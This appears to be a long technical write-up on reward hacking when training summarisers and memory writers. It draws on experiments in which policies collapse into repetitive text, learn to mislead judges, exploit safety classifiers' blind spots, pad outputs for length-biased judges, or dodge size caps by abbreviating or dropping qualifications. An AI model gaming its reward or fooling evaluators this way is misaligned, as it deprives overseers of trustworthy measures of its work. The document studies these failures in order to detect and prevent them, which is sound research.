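stin.cm's *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, a write-up on a personal website, documents this in a small experiment. The site's author trained a summariser with 1.7 billion parameters on 48 records of coding agents at work. It read up to 2,048 tokens of a record and wrote at most 256. A frozen language model of the same size supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4, as a blind judge, rated the summaries for faithfulness and coherence from 1 to 5. Before training, the summariser averaged 2.1 for faithfulness.

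With O for the source and C for the summary, the main rewards were:

- p(C|O), the probability that the scorer assigns to the summary after reading the source;
- p(O|C), the probability that it assigns to the source after reading the summary;
- the lower of these two;
- log p(C|O) − log p(C), which measures how much more probable the summary becomes once the scorer has read the source.

The name refers to the idea that a detective's notes are good if they leave nothing surprising in the novel, which is what p(O|C) measures. But stin.cm's *Poirot's Judgement*, the first part of the study, had found p(C|O) to be the better measure. The test paired faithful summaries from leading language models with flawed ones the author wrote by hand. p(C|O) scored the faithful summary higher in 44 of 48 pairs, and p(O|C) did so in 32. When the flaw was invented information, the figures were 45 and 24, so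 p(O|C) did no better than chance.

The author therefore used p(C|O) as the first reward. Within 30 steps, faithfulness had fallen to the minimum.

| Step | Reward | Faithfulness | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −1.37 | 2 | A readable summary with invented error messages |
| 30 | −1.08 | 1 | A name from the source code, over and over |
| 90 | not given | not given | Long strings of digits |
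| 190 | −0.31 | not given | Alternating dashes and quotation marks |

The rewards appear to be average log-probabilities per token. If so, the typical token had a probability of about 0.25 at step 10 and 0.73 at step 190. Repetition can easily produce such high probabilities, because after the same name has appeared ten times in a row, a language model assigns a high probability to an eleventh. If the first 6 tokens of a summary average −3 and the next 250 average −0.05, the whole summary scores −0.12.

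A useful summary cannot score that well, because anyone summarising the auditors' report has to choose among many true statements, and the scorer can't confidently predict the choice. Even in an accurate sentence, it might give the word "unsigned" a probability of only 0.2. The reward therefore penalises the specific details that make a summary informative.

The author tried a KL penalty five times as strong. The output stayed readable for longer, but faithfulness still never rose above 2. Using the lower of p(C|O) and p(O|C) as the reward didn't help either. The summariser learned to output words such as "dir" and "serial" that were fairly probable in both directions, and faithfulness fell to 1 by step 20. The author suggests that this reward fails faster because gradients pass only through the lower score, but GRPO doesn't pass gradients through the reward at all. The difference in speed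 may be chance, since there was only one run of each kind, rated about every ten steps.

Subtracting log p(C) worked better. A string of digits that is equally probable with and without the source now earns nothing. A file name with a log-probability of −0.5 after the source and −6 without it earns 5.5. The author ran this version four times with different random seeds.

| Step | Reward | Mean faithfulness | Range |
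|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.67 | 3.0 | 2–4 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 3.0 | 2–4 |
| 40 | 0.44 | 1.5 | 1–2 |
| 70 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1–2 |

None of the four runs ended in repeated names, digits or punctuation. But between steps 10 and 70, the reward rose from 0.67 to 1.67 while mean faithfulness fell from 3.0 to 1.5. The summaries drifted into comments about the task and broken formatting. Both figures were low at step 40, but the reward then nearly quadrupled while faithfulness did not improve.

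The final reward, p(O|C), produced one summary rated 4 at step 30 and then erratic results. The author considers this reward honest but hard to optimise, and argues that it was low when the summaries were bad. Of the six rewards the author lists, the two lowest went with the two worst ratings, but the summary rated 4 had only the fourth-highest reward. Even with a frozen scorer, these rewards are hard to compare, because each training step used a single record and some records are easier to predict than others.

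The author proposes log p(O|C) − log p(O) as a next step. Under GRPO, subtracting log p(O) would not change the update, because the term is the same for every summary of one source and cancels out, like the no-memory term in InfoMem. However, log p(C) does affect the update because it varies between summaries.

This very small study is weak evidence about which reward is best. Every reward except the fourth had a single run, all the ratings came from one judge model, and nobody appears to have reviewed or repeated the work. The collapse under p(C|O) is more convincing, because the published outputs show it plainly and the arithmetic explains it.

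### Good instruments and bad rewards

The 48 pairs tested whether p(C|O) could rank summaries that a person or a capable model might write. None of the flawed summaries repeated one name a hundred times, so the test missed the kind of output that training later made common. A designer's check of sampled outputs before training misses such outputs too.

Cheating is also easier when the summariser controls the scored text. Under p(C|O), it chooses the tokens whose probability becomes its reward, whereas p(O|C) scores the source, which it cannot change. However, p(O|C) is less sensitive to errors, because one false detail in a short summary may hardly affect the probability of 2,048 source tokens.

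Larger experiments confirm that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test is an incomplete guide to how well it works as a training reward. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a large model as the gold standard, trained smaller judges to imitate its scores, then froze each judge and trained policies against it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that gave scores directly reached an agreement of 87.8 with the gold standard, where 100 is perfect, and 89.7 when given written marking criteria for each task. In both cases, the policy's score from the judge rose during training, but its score from the gold standard eventually fell. A KL penalty did not prevent this in the runs without criteria.

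A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned before scoring had a lower agreement, 85.9, but the policies trained against it earned high gold-standard scores. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of the most successful policy, they found it had learned to write text that misled the gold-standard judge as well. The same text also did well with a different judge on a public benchmark, so neither the training reward nor the independent score revealed the problem.

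More accurate judges offer some protection. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics against frozen judges that saw the problem and the solution but no answer key. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of test answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. During training, the share of wrong answers that this judge accepted rose from 27% to 86%. For a 7-billion-parameter judge from the same family, it rose from 16% to 47%. Across 12 combinations of judge and policy, judges that were initially better at separating right from wrong answers were fooled less by the end (rank correlation −0.69).

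Wang also trained both policies with the true answers as the reward. The larger policy improved by about 5 percentage points and the smaller one by too little to detect. The judge therefore can't explain the smaller policy's lack of improvement, though it probably does explain the decline.

A difference between the judges may explain why the two studies seem to conflict. Wang's judges differed widely in initial accuracy, while most of those that Liu and colleagues trained agreed with the gold standard to within a few points. A test on fixed answers may be good enough to reject a poor judge but not to choose between good ones. Unlike Wang's judges, Tencent's marks against a key, so a fluent wrong answer should be less likely to pass. The judge still depends on the key and the questions being good.

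A policy doesn't always learn to exploit a frozen judge's errors. One judge, Jev, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses in a test set, an obvious weakness for a policy to exploit. Lee and colleagues trained two models to avoid harmful responses, using Jev's probability as the reward and a second judge to measure what Jev missed. Harmful responses that Jev confidently passed became less common in all 11 runs, significantly so in seven. They usually declined more slowly than those Jev caught, so they made up a growing share of the harmful responses that remained. When the researchers rounded Jev's probability to 0 or 1 before using it as the reward, confidently passed harmful responses became more common in both runs. The judge and its errors were the same, so how a designer converts a verdict into a reward can matter as much as the verdict's accuracy. The second judge may miss some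 of the same harmful responses as Jev.

### Several judges at once

If one judge has exploitable errors, an obvious response is to average several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out how much this can help. If J judges have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ, the variance of the panel's error is

σ² · [1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J]

Averaging the scores of five judges with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single judge's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five judges reduce it only to 0.6 of the original, and fifty to 0.51. Under Afrin and Shihab's assumptions, the upper limit on how much optimisation overrates the best-scoring of K candidates, on average, is proportional to the square root of this variance, so five judges with a correlation of 0.5 lower that limit by only 23%, compared with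 40% for the variance.

Designers sometimes treat disagreement between judges as a warning sign. It exposes errors that only some judges make, but not errors that all of them share. Suppose every judge on a panel adds 0.2 to any memory that opens with a confident statement. The scores are then the same as if such memories really were 0.2 better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the judges' scores alone can distinguish the two cases. The designer needs outside information, such as a human check or an exact answer.

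Different evaluators often make the same errors. Llama-Guard-3, another safety classifier, missed 15 of the 30 harmful responses that Jev had confidently passed. Lee and colleagues would have expected it to miss about 3 if the errors were independent. They also had people label responses from the end of training, and the labellers found that ten of those Jev had confidently passed were harmful. None of the general-purpose models they tried as judges, including leading commercial ones, caught more than one of the ten.

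*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested a panel as a training reward on school mathematics. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, but in both cases accuracy improved at first and then declined while the reward kept rising. Other results are more favourable. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles of reward models as more robust but more compute-intensive to train or run, and Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles often reduced over-optimisation. The benefit was greater when the members already differed before they were trained to predict preferences. A panel made from one base model with five different prompts would therefore probably help little. Taking the lower of p(C|O) and p(O|C) was similar, since both scores came from the same frozen model.

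### Replacing or retraining the evaluator

A designer can instead change the evaluator during training, so the writer has less time to adapt to any one set of errors. This helps only if the replacement has different errors. Jev's new version confidently passed 29 harmful responses in the test set, compared with 30 for the old one, so switching between them would have changed little.

Retraining the evaluator on the writer's latest outputs is more targeted. If people mark the repeated names as bad summaries, a reward model can learn to score them low. Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking describes several methods that alternate between updating the policy and its evaluator, some of which train the evaluator specifically against the policy's current exploits. The survey also warns that the policy and evaluator can settle on the same shortcuts without outside information. In URPO, one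 project it covers, a model's own judgements often weren't enough to produce a reliable evaluator without human preference data.

A single repair may also just replace one shortcut with another. Before subtracting log p(C), the Poirot study tried a simpler rule that gave a reward of −10 to any summary that was too predictable without the source. At step 30, a summary had the right file and the right fix, and was rated 4 for faithfulness. By step 50, faithfulness had fallen to 1 because the summariser had learned to stay just within the predictability limit. Another repair might have worked for longer, but someone would have had to notice the new shortcut first.

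The designer also loses the benefit of freezing each time the evaluator changes, because scores from before and after the change are no longer on the same scale. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the checks on stored examples after a version update, and retesting how the judge behaves as a training reward. For a switch to a different judge, they recommend redoing the whole validation, including a new human audit.

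A compromise is to freeze the evaluator for part of training, change it at a planned point, and score the same stored memories with both versions. Suppose the old evaluator gives the memories from step 500 a score of 0.70 and the new one gives them 0.66. The 0.04 drop comes from the change of evaluator, and the designer can measure later progress from 0.66. If the new evaluator gives the memories from step 100 a score of 0.68, the writer's apparent progress since then was probably an error in the old evaluator, and the designer should read the memories before training further.

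## Length caps and size penalties

Even with a frozen evaluator, a writer can often raise its score by writing more. It can copy most of the source, which lets a reader find nearly every answer, or it can add padding, because many judges score longer texts higher even when the extra words add little. Designers can impose a length cap, which is a hard limit on size, or a size penalty, which lowers the reward as the text grows.

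### How a cap turns copying into selection

Suppose the 41,000-token report in the running example contains 200 facts, each of which takes 16 tokens to write down. Only 40 matter to later readers, and all the questions are about those 40. An indiscriminate writer records facts in the order it meets them until the memory is full. A selective writer records only the facts that matter. If the important facts are spread evenly through the report, the two writers' expected scores are as follows.

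| Cap in tokens | Facts that fit | Indiscriminate writer | Selective writer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |
| 256 | 16 | 8% | 40% | 32 points |
| 640 | 40 | 20% | 100% | 80 points |
| 1,600 | 100 | 50% | 100% | 50 points |
| 3,200 | 200 | 100% | 100% | none |

At 3,200 tokens, both writers get full marks, so training doesn't favour the selective one. A memory of that size is 13 times shorter than the report because it leaves out the filler around the facts, so a high compression ratio doesn't prove that a writer selects which facts to keep. Selection matters most at 640 tokens, where the important facts just fit. At 64 tokens, the writers' scores differ by less than one question in ten, which is too small a difference to detect on a single report.

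Without a tight cap, a trained writer may keep nearly everything. Mem-α, the memory system of Wang and colleagues, limits one part of its memory to 512 tokens but lets its lists of facts and events grow. On NLU, a task in which the model learns to label user commands from examples, its memories averaged 6,500 tokens for sources of about 6,100. Keeping every example may be sensible there, since any of them could help with a later command, but a good score is then little evidence of the writer's ability to select what to keep.

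*FlexA-Mem* (2026) describes an agent memory that adapts to its budget. Raw text makes up 68.2% of its tokens at a budget of 8,000 and 73.5% at 32,000, while the share of short excerpts falls from 7.4% to 2.4%. The change is modest but in the direction expected from the example.

### Padding and length bias

Length bias is a judge's tendency to prefer longer text regardless of its content. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) traced much of the reward gain from training on human preferences to longer outputs. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites their work for one cause of the bias. The answers people chose in reward models' training data tend to be longer, so a reward model can learn length as a stand-in for quality.

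More recent judges also favour longer answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) studied language models grading medical answers. Among answers to the same question graded by the same judge, doubling the length was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher and a ranking 1.31 places better. In longer conversations, the ranking improvement reached 3 places. Longer medical answers may also be more complete, so these figures are an upper estimate of the bias.

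*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) gives a simple formula that takes some account of quality:

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when the better answer is shorter

An experiment by Stiennon and colleagues allows a similar calculation for summaries. They asked people to improve existing summaries, then had other labellers and two reward models compare each edited version with the original. The table shows how often each preferred the edited version.

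| Who compared them | Edit made it longer | Edit made it shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 88.6% | 76.2% | 12.4 points |
| Reward model, 1.3 billion parameters | 86.8% | 63.6% | 23.2 points |
| Reward model, 6.7 billion parameters | 89.2% | 66.0% | 23.2 points |

The labellers may have favoured the longer edits more often because those edits were better improvements. The reward models' additional 11 points are harder to explain that way. The models identified good additions about as well as people did but often failed to identify good cuts, and the larger model was no less biased than the smaller one. A policy trained against either model would gain more reward by adding text than by removing it.

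The policies trained by Stiennon and colleagues learned to write longer summaries than the references. To estimate how much the extra length helped, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts which of two summaries a labeller will prefer, using the identity of each writer and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the preference expected for summaries of equal length. With length controlled this way, the policies' preference rate against the references fell by about 5%, but labellers would still prefer the 6.7-billion-parameter policy about 65% of the time. Length explained about a third of that policy's advantage over an imitation-trained model of the same size.

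Most of the improvement therefore remained after adjusting for length. The adjustment may even have removed too much, because a regression on length cannot separate useful coverage from padding. A longer summary can cover more of the post, and labellers were right to value that within the 48-token limit.

### A length reward that ran into the cap

A cap can do harm if the reward still encourages length. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions. They deliberately used a poor proxy reward that counted citations, legal jargon and words but ignored whether the answer was right. They cut off each output at 256 tokens and prompted the model to put its answer at the end.

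During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. The true reward was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer. The results on 320 test questions were as follows.

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 107 words | 193 words |
| Outputs with an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct answers, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
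| Correct answers, out of those given | 55.6% | 65.7% |

Outputs averaged 136 tokens at step 5 and 250 in the second half of training, and the average ended at exactly 256. The length reward rose up to about 308 words, which is more than fit in 256 tokens, so adding words always increased it. Judging by the published weights, the extra words accounted for only about 0.4 of the 2.2-point rise in reward. The rest came from citations and jargon, which longer outputs also had more room for.

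Most answers are probably missing because the output reached the length limit before the model gave one. Sahoo and Shenk also consider that the model may have learned to avoid committing to an answer, and they offer a proof that never answering is an optimal policy under this reward. But the proof assumes that answering doesn't affect the features that earn reward, so it shows only that answering brings no benefit, not that withholding an answer is better. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would help separate the two explanations, but they leave this to future work. They trained the model only once, and the 65.7% rests on about 35 answers, so it is weak evidence that the model could still reason correctly.

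The cap limited the output's size but couldn't make the model choose useful content, because the reward gave no credit for it. A model writing a memory could also lose its main conclusion to the cap if it leaves that conclusion until last. Sahoo and Shenk suggest asking the model to give its answer first and ending the length reward below the generation limit.

### Rewards for a smaller memory

A hard cap is simple, and a writer can't exceed it in exchange for a better score elsewhere. But it sets the same limit for a dense source as for a repetitive one, and it gives no incentive to write less than the maximum. Some projects therefore make the reward depend on size.

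*TRUSTMEM* (Yang, Paul and colleagues, 2026) discourages excessive copying with the same compression reward as Mem-α, one minus the ratio of memory length to source length. Both projects give it a weight of 0.05 in their main experiments. At that weight, copying the entire report in the running example would lower the reward by 0.05, while each right answer adds 0.1. Copying therefore raises the total reward if it produces even one more right answer. A memory of 640 tokens earns only 0.003 more than one of 3,200 tokens.

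A small weight on the size penalty can still matter, because GRPO enlarges small differences in reward. If every memory in a group leads to seven right answers out of ten, a difference of 0.003 in the size penalty may decide which memories training reinforces.

Yang and colleagues found that the reward improved accuracy as well as discouraging copying. Without it, their system did worse at retrieving facts, learning from examples and summarising long texts, and its overall score fell from 66.3 to 61.8. They suggest that compact memories are more useful for later tasks because they contain less redundancy. The comparison doesn't include memory sizes, so it doesn't show how much shorter the memories became.

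Wang and colleagues varied the weight. Each cell below gives the resulting memory's average length in tokens and its score. SQuAD consists of questions about documents, PubMed requires the model to learn how to label sentences from medical abstracts, and BookSum tests summaries of book chapters.

| Weight of compression reward | SQuAD | NLU | PubMed | BookSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,700; 0.817 | 5,400; 0.629 | 12,500; 0.572 | 4,500; 0.183 |
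| 0.05 | 10,100; 0.786 | 6,500; 0.658 | 12,300; 0.545 | 2,200; 0.187 |
| 0.2 | 9,800; 0.822 | 800; 0.176 | 400; 0.401 | 3,000; 0.193 |
| 0.4 | 8,800; 0.691 | 1,400; 0.405 | 1,300; 0.455 | 1,500; 0.201 |
| Length of source | 10,600 | 6,100 | 16,700 | 15,400 |

A penalty weight of 0.05 halved the length of the BookSum memories without lowering the score, but it had little effect on length elsewhere. At 0.2, the NLU memories shrank from 6,500 tokens to 800 and the score fell from 0.658 to 0.176. The SQuAD memories remained nearly as long as the source. Each SQuAD source comes with almost a hundred questions, so a writer can leave out little without lowering the score.

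Shortening the memory on NLU lowered even the proxy reward, because it gained about 0.19 from compression and lost 0.48 in accuracy. On PubMed the gain and loss were both about 0.14, and on TREC-C, a third labelling task, the gain was 0.18 and the loss was 0.11. One policy handles all these tasks, so it may have learned to write short memories where that raised the reward and then done the same on NLU. The NLU score was also higher at a weight of 0.4 than at 0.2, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

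### A penalty with thresholds

Fei and colleagues, who trained Tencent's memory writer, use a penalty that allows some growth for free. They divide the number of tokens added to the memory bank by the number of tokens in the chunk to get the growth g. Each memory framework has a lower threshold ℓ, below which growth costs nothing, and an upper threshold u, where the penalty reaches its maximum. The position between them is

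x = (g − ℓ) / (u − ℓ), limited to between 0 and 1

and the penalty is

pen = (e^(3x) − 1) / (e³ − 1)

Suppose that a chunk has 1,024 tokens and that the thresholds ℓ and u are 0.1 and 0.5. Halfway between the thresholds, x is 0.5 and the penalty is 3.48 / 19.09 = 0.18. The penalty is multiplied by 0.3 and subtracted from the chunk's score, which lowers the score by about 0.05.

| Tokens added | x | Cost |
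|---|---|---|
| Up to 102 | 0 | 0 |
| 307 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 410 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| 512 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 1 | 0.30 |

The penalty rises slowly at first and steeply near the upper threshold, so a writer can record an unusually informative chunk at some length without losing much. But over-storing still increases the total reward if it adds more than 0.3 to the recall score. Answers that depend on several chunks carry twice the weight, so an improvement of 0.15 on those is enough to offset the penalty. Past the upper threshold the penalty stays at 0.3, so a writer that has already reached it loses nothing more by copying the whole chunk.

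This penalty gives an empty memory no advantage over a modest one, unlike a compression ratio. Fei and colleagues count tokens instead of records because a writer could avoid a penalty on the number of records by making existing records longer.

Other designs tie the cost of length to success. *CMI-Mem* (2026) applies its length penalty as a multiplier, so brevity alone earns nothing when the rest of the reward is zero. It also lowers the reward when the writer adds the same content more than once in a session. *HMPO* (2026), which deals with written reasoning, warns that a simple length penalty can lead a model to give very short, wrong answers. Its alternative gives an answer of n tokens, with a budget of b, the reward

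min(1, cos(πn / 2b) + λ) if the answer is correct and n < b, and 0 otherwise

where λ sets how much a correct answer near the limit still earns. An answer that uses half the budget earns 0.71 + λ, up to the maximum of 1. A wrong answer earns nothing however short it is, but neither does a correct answer one token over budget.

*Mem-π* (2026) uses both a hard cap and a length penalty. Memories can't exceed 256 tokens, and the penalty is at most 0.1, against a task reward of 0 or 1. At the lengths the memories reached, the penalty was about 0.05. A penalty this small is unlikely to outweigh the difference between success and failure. It would also be too weak to stop copying, which the hard cap prevents.

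### Questions about what the writer should leave out

A size penalty measures volume, so a writer can satisfy it by storing irrelevant material in fewer words. Fei and colleagues tested selection more directly by adding trap questions, which ask about something not worth storing, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The correct reply is that the memory has no record of it. If the writer has stored the encouragement, even in a shortened form, the search is likely to return it and the answer model will probably give the wrong reply.

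For the auditors' report, a trap might be the question "Which pleasantries did the chair use to welcome shareholders?" Suppose a chunk has this trap and three ordinary questions, all weighted equally. A writer that stores everything scores 0.75 because it fails the trap, one that stores nothing scores 0.25 because it passes only the trap, and one that stores only the useful facts scores 1.

About 5% of the questions about single chunks were traps (8,599 traps and 164,576 ordinary questions). Fei and colleagues allowed at most one trap per chunk, so about 15% of the 57,616 chunks had one. Failing every trap would therefore lower the local score by only about 0.04 on average. In the coding conversations for Tencent's own framework, only about 3% of chunks had a trap, so the growth penalty was the main protection against over-storing there.

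The traps also depend on what the designer considers irrelevant. Greetings and vague praise are easy cases, but a passing remark that someone dislikes flying may look trivial until that person asks for travel advice. Fei and colleagues include separate questions that reward keeping lasting personal details of this kind.

### Ways around a limit

When length is capped or penalised, a writer can save space by making the text harder to read. It might shorten the auditors' objection to "aud obj rev uns contr". A language model may decode this correctly, while a person could read "uns" as unsigned, unsettled or unsuccessful. If the reward depends only on the model's answers, training will favour the abbreviation whenever it makes room for another useful fact. This is a prediction from the scoring rule, not a reported result.

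Length limits can also lead a model to drop qualifications. In the running example, dropping the warning that the profit figure depends on disputed contracts saves about 15 tokens, which makes room for roughly one more fact. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing length uniformly can remove informative content. It also argues that correcting one bias in a reward model can shift optimisation towards others, such as a preference for overconfident text. Removing a qualification makes a statement both shorter and more confident, so a length penalty and a judge with that bias might both favour it.

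An agent can also move text somewhere that the designer doesn't count. The agent in *Memex(RL)* (2026) loses reward when its working context overflows, but it can store its experience outside the context and read it back with a tool. The training encourages this by penalising redundant calls to other tools. This is a reasonable design, not gaming, but a short context doesn't show that the agent has condensed anything. Mem-π removes repeated instructions and formatting markers before counting a memory's tokens, so that the penalty applies only to real content. If the reader still saw the removed text, a writer could hide information in it without being penalised.

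A limit on each reading also does not restrict the number of readings. Xiong and colleagues' reader for video memories, for example, used every permitted search round until they penalised it for doing so. A designer who wants to limit the total amount read should therefore count everything the reader receives over the whole task, including search results and files.

### Plotting score against size

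The designer can learn more by testing a writer at several caps than at one. In the table of caps above, the indiscriminate writer's score rises linearly until all 200 facts fit, while the selective writer's score reaches its maximum at 640 tokens. A curve that rises early and then levels off is evidence of selection. If the score is the same at every size, the few necessary facts may fit in the smallest memory, or the reader may not need the memory, and the no-memory score helps distinguish these cases.

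Each point on the curve should come from a writer that was given its cap before writing. Cutting a finished 256-token memory down to 64 tokens mostly tests which facts the writer happened to put first. A trained writer may need a separate training run at each size.

A method's advantage can also depend on the cap. In *FlexA-Mem*, a component called fit-or-degrade raised the accuracy of an existing memory system, A-Mem, by 13.4% with a budget of 4,000 tokens and by 5.7% with 8,000. For a variant of the system, the gains were 13.9% and 3.7%. Testing at only one of these budgets would give a misleading impression of how useful the component is.

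Systems are easiest to compare at equal length. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers gave the first three sentences of a news article an average rating of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the human-written reference. But the opening sentences averaged 475 characters, and the references 314. A linear regression predicted that the opening sentences would score 5.68 at the references' length, which reduces their lead from 0.69 to 0.14. The prediction is rough, because the estimated benefit of 100 extra characters ranged from 0.14 to 1.28 points across sources and tended to be smaller for summaries that were already long.

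Wang and colleagues compare Mem-α with MemAgent, which rewrites a single short memory. Their table also includes Mem-α with its strongest compression reward, which brings its memories closer in size to MemAgent's.

| Task | MemAgent | Mem-α, weight 0.05 | Mem-α, weight 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC-C | 1,240 tokens; 0.562 | 4,000 tokens; 0.666 | 700 tokens; 0.475 |
| NLU | 990 tokens; 0.290 | 6,500 tokens; 0.658 | 1,400 tokens; 0.405 |
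| PubMed | 940 tokens; 0.343 | 12,300 tokens; 0.545 | 1,300 tokens; 0.455 |

At a weight of 0.05, Mem-α beats MemAgent on all three tasks, with memories 3 to 13 times as long. At 0.4, its lead shrinks from 0.37 to 0.12 on NLU and from 0.20 to 0.11 on PubMed, and it falls behind on TREC-C with a smaller memory. Wang and colleagues attribute MemAgent's weaker results to its unstructured memory, but memory size may explain part of the difference.

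The baseline is uncertain too. Yang and colleagues also tested MemAgent on these tasks and reported scores equivalent to 0.535, 0.574 and 0.616. Their NLU score is twice the one in the table, and their PubMed score is higher than any of the Mem-α results. Someone would need to run both systems with the same reader and prompts at several matched sizes to determine which selects better.

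## Held-out readers and control runs

Comparing two writers at the same memory size is fairer, but the result still depends on the reader. A frozen reader has fixed biases, such as relying on the last figure in a list, and a writer that trains against it for long enough can adapt to them. A designer can test for this by giving the finished memories to held-out readers, which are models or people that took no part in producing the training reward. If the writer has learned to select and preserve information, its memories should help the held-out readers too.

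A reader may also give good answers that depend little on the memory's content. Control runs test for this by removing the memory, swapping it for another, or changing a fact in it, then checking whether the answers change.

### The share of a gain that transfers

The raw scores of different readers are hard to compare, because a strong reader may do well with no memory at all. The designer should therefore measure each reader against its own no-memory score:

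gain(r) = S(w, r) − S(∅, r)

Here S(w, r) is the score of reader r with writer w's memories, and S(∅, r) is its score without any. The transfer share is then

transfer share = (mean gain of the held-out readers) / (gain of the training reader)

Suppose the memories in the running example raise the training reader's accuracy from 0.40 to 0.70, one held-out reader's from 0.50 to 0.65, and another's from 0.30 to 0.51. The held-out gains are 0.15 and 0.21, which average 0.18, so the transfer share is 0.18 / 0.30 = 60%. The first held-out reader's final accuracy is close to the training reader's, although the memories helped it only half as much.

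A share near zero is a strong sign that the writer has adapted to one reader. A share near 100% gives no sign of this, and values in between are harder to interpret.

### Crediting each rewrite

Tang and colleagues tested their writer with several readers. Their training method, memory gain policy optimisation (MGPO), starts from a problem of credit. A memory may earn a high score because of what earlier revisions recorded, even if the latest revision added nothing. They therefore have the frozen reader work from the memory before and after each rewrite, on the current chunk and every later one. The credit for rewrite t is

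MGₜ = Σ [F(mₜ, cⱼ) − F(mₜ₋₁, cⱼ)], summed over chunks j = t to N

where F(m, c) is the reader's score on chunk c with memory m. If three chunks remain and the reader scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4 with the old memory and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 with the new one, the rewrite earns 0 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. A rewrite that leaves a good memory unchanged earns nothing, apart from noise in the reader's answers. Each rewrite also affects the ones after it, so the update uses the sum of its own gain and all later gains.

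That sum equals the reader's total score over the remaining chunks, minus what the reader would have scored on them with the old memory left unchanged. The subtracted amount doesn't depend on the new rewrite. Tang and colleagues prove that subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of training, so its benefit is to reduce noise. In a test on the untrained writer, the subtraction cut the variance of the training signal by about 25% (95% confidence interval 6% to 43%). MGPO should therefore help a writer learn, but it doesn't remove any shortcut that the reader's score allows.

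Before training, the writer's memories averaged 202 tokens and lowered the reader's F1 scores. The reader scored 37.8 on entity clusters with these memories and 40.0 with no memory. On relations between entities, it scored 15.5 with them and 18.0 without. After training, the memories averaged 43 tokens, and the reader's scores rose to 51.3 on entity clusters and 26.5 on relations.

### One writer and six readers

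Tang and colleagues then gave the trained writer's memories to five readers that had played no part in training.

| Reader | Clusters, no memory | Clusters, with memory | Gain on clusters | Gain on relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (training reader) | 40.0 | 51.3 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.3 | 44.5 | 10.2 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.2 | 50.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 34.5 | 41.5 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
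| Nemo-12B | 39.3 | 42.0 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Phi-4-14B | 38.3 | 46.6 | 8.3 | 8.5 |

The held-out readers gained an average of 6.7 points on clusters, a transfer share of about 60%, and 5.8 points on relations, a share of 69%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the writer learned a reusable form of memory rather than one specialised for a particular reader. The results rule out a private code, which would not have helped Phi-4 by 8.3 points.

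The results from held-out readers do not rule out partial specialisation. The training reader gained more on clusters than any other reader and tied for the highest gain on relations. This is weak evidence on its own, because any one of the six readers would come first by chance one time in six. But two of the five held-out readers belong to the same Qwen3 family as the training reader, and without them the transfer share on clusters falls to 53%.

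In one published example of these memories, the source is a paper about OHEM, a method for detecting objects in pictures. The memory names the method, a metric, the task and one dataset, then lists all six pairs of these items, although finding such pairs is the reader's job. Three chunks later, a reader with this memory correctly linked OHEM to the dataset, while a reader without it linked OHEM to a piece of software the paper mentions in passing.

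The memory omits the method's two accuracy figures and a second dataset, all of which appear in the same sentence of the source. Omitting them may be sensible for the extraction task, but a reader who wanted to know how accurate OHEM is couldn't find out from the memory. All six readers had the same task, so the table shows only that different models can use the memory for that task.

A held-out reader might also gain less for reasons unrelated to specialisation. Qwen3-32B does well without a memory and may have less room to improve, while Nemo-12B may be poor at using notes of any kind. To separate these explanations, it helps to split each gain in two:

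gain over no memory = (untrained writer − no memory) + (trained writer − untrained writer)

On clusters, the untrained writer's memories lowered the training reader's score by 2.2 points and training added 13.5, for a net gain of 11.3. Tang and colleagues do not report how the other five readers scored with the untrained writer's memories, so it is unclear how much training contributed to their results. Nemo-12B, for example, had a net gain of 2.7 points. If the untrained memories lowered its score by 8 points, training added 10.7, or 79% of what it added for the training reader. If they raised its score by 2 points, training added only 0.7, or 5%.

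Tang and colleagues could measure how much of the training benefit each reader received by running five more evaluations, with no new training. They could also train a second writer with Nemo-12B as its reader to find out whether a low figure reflects specialisation or a poor reader. If each writer worked best with its own reader, specialisation would be the better explanation.

Xiong and colleagues report scores for video memories written by the untrained writer. Training the writer raised accuracy with the original 9-billion-parameter reader, whose recorded searches helped produce the reward, by 3.85 points on the training dataset and 3.80 on a different one. With a 27-billion-parameter reader, accuracy rose by only 0.97 and 0.60 points, or 25% and 16% of the original reader's gains.

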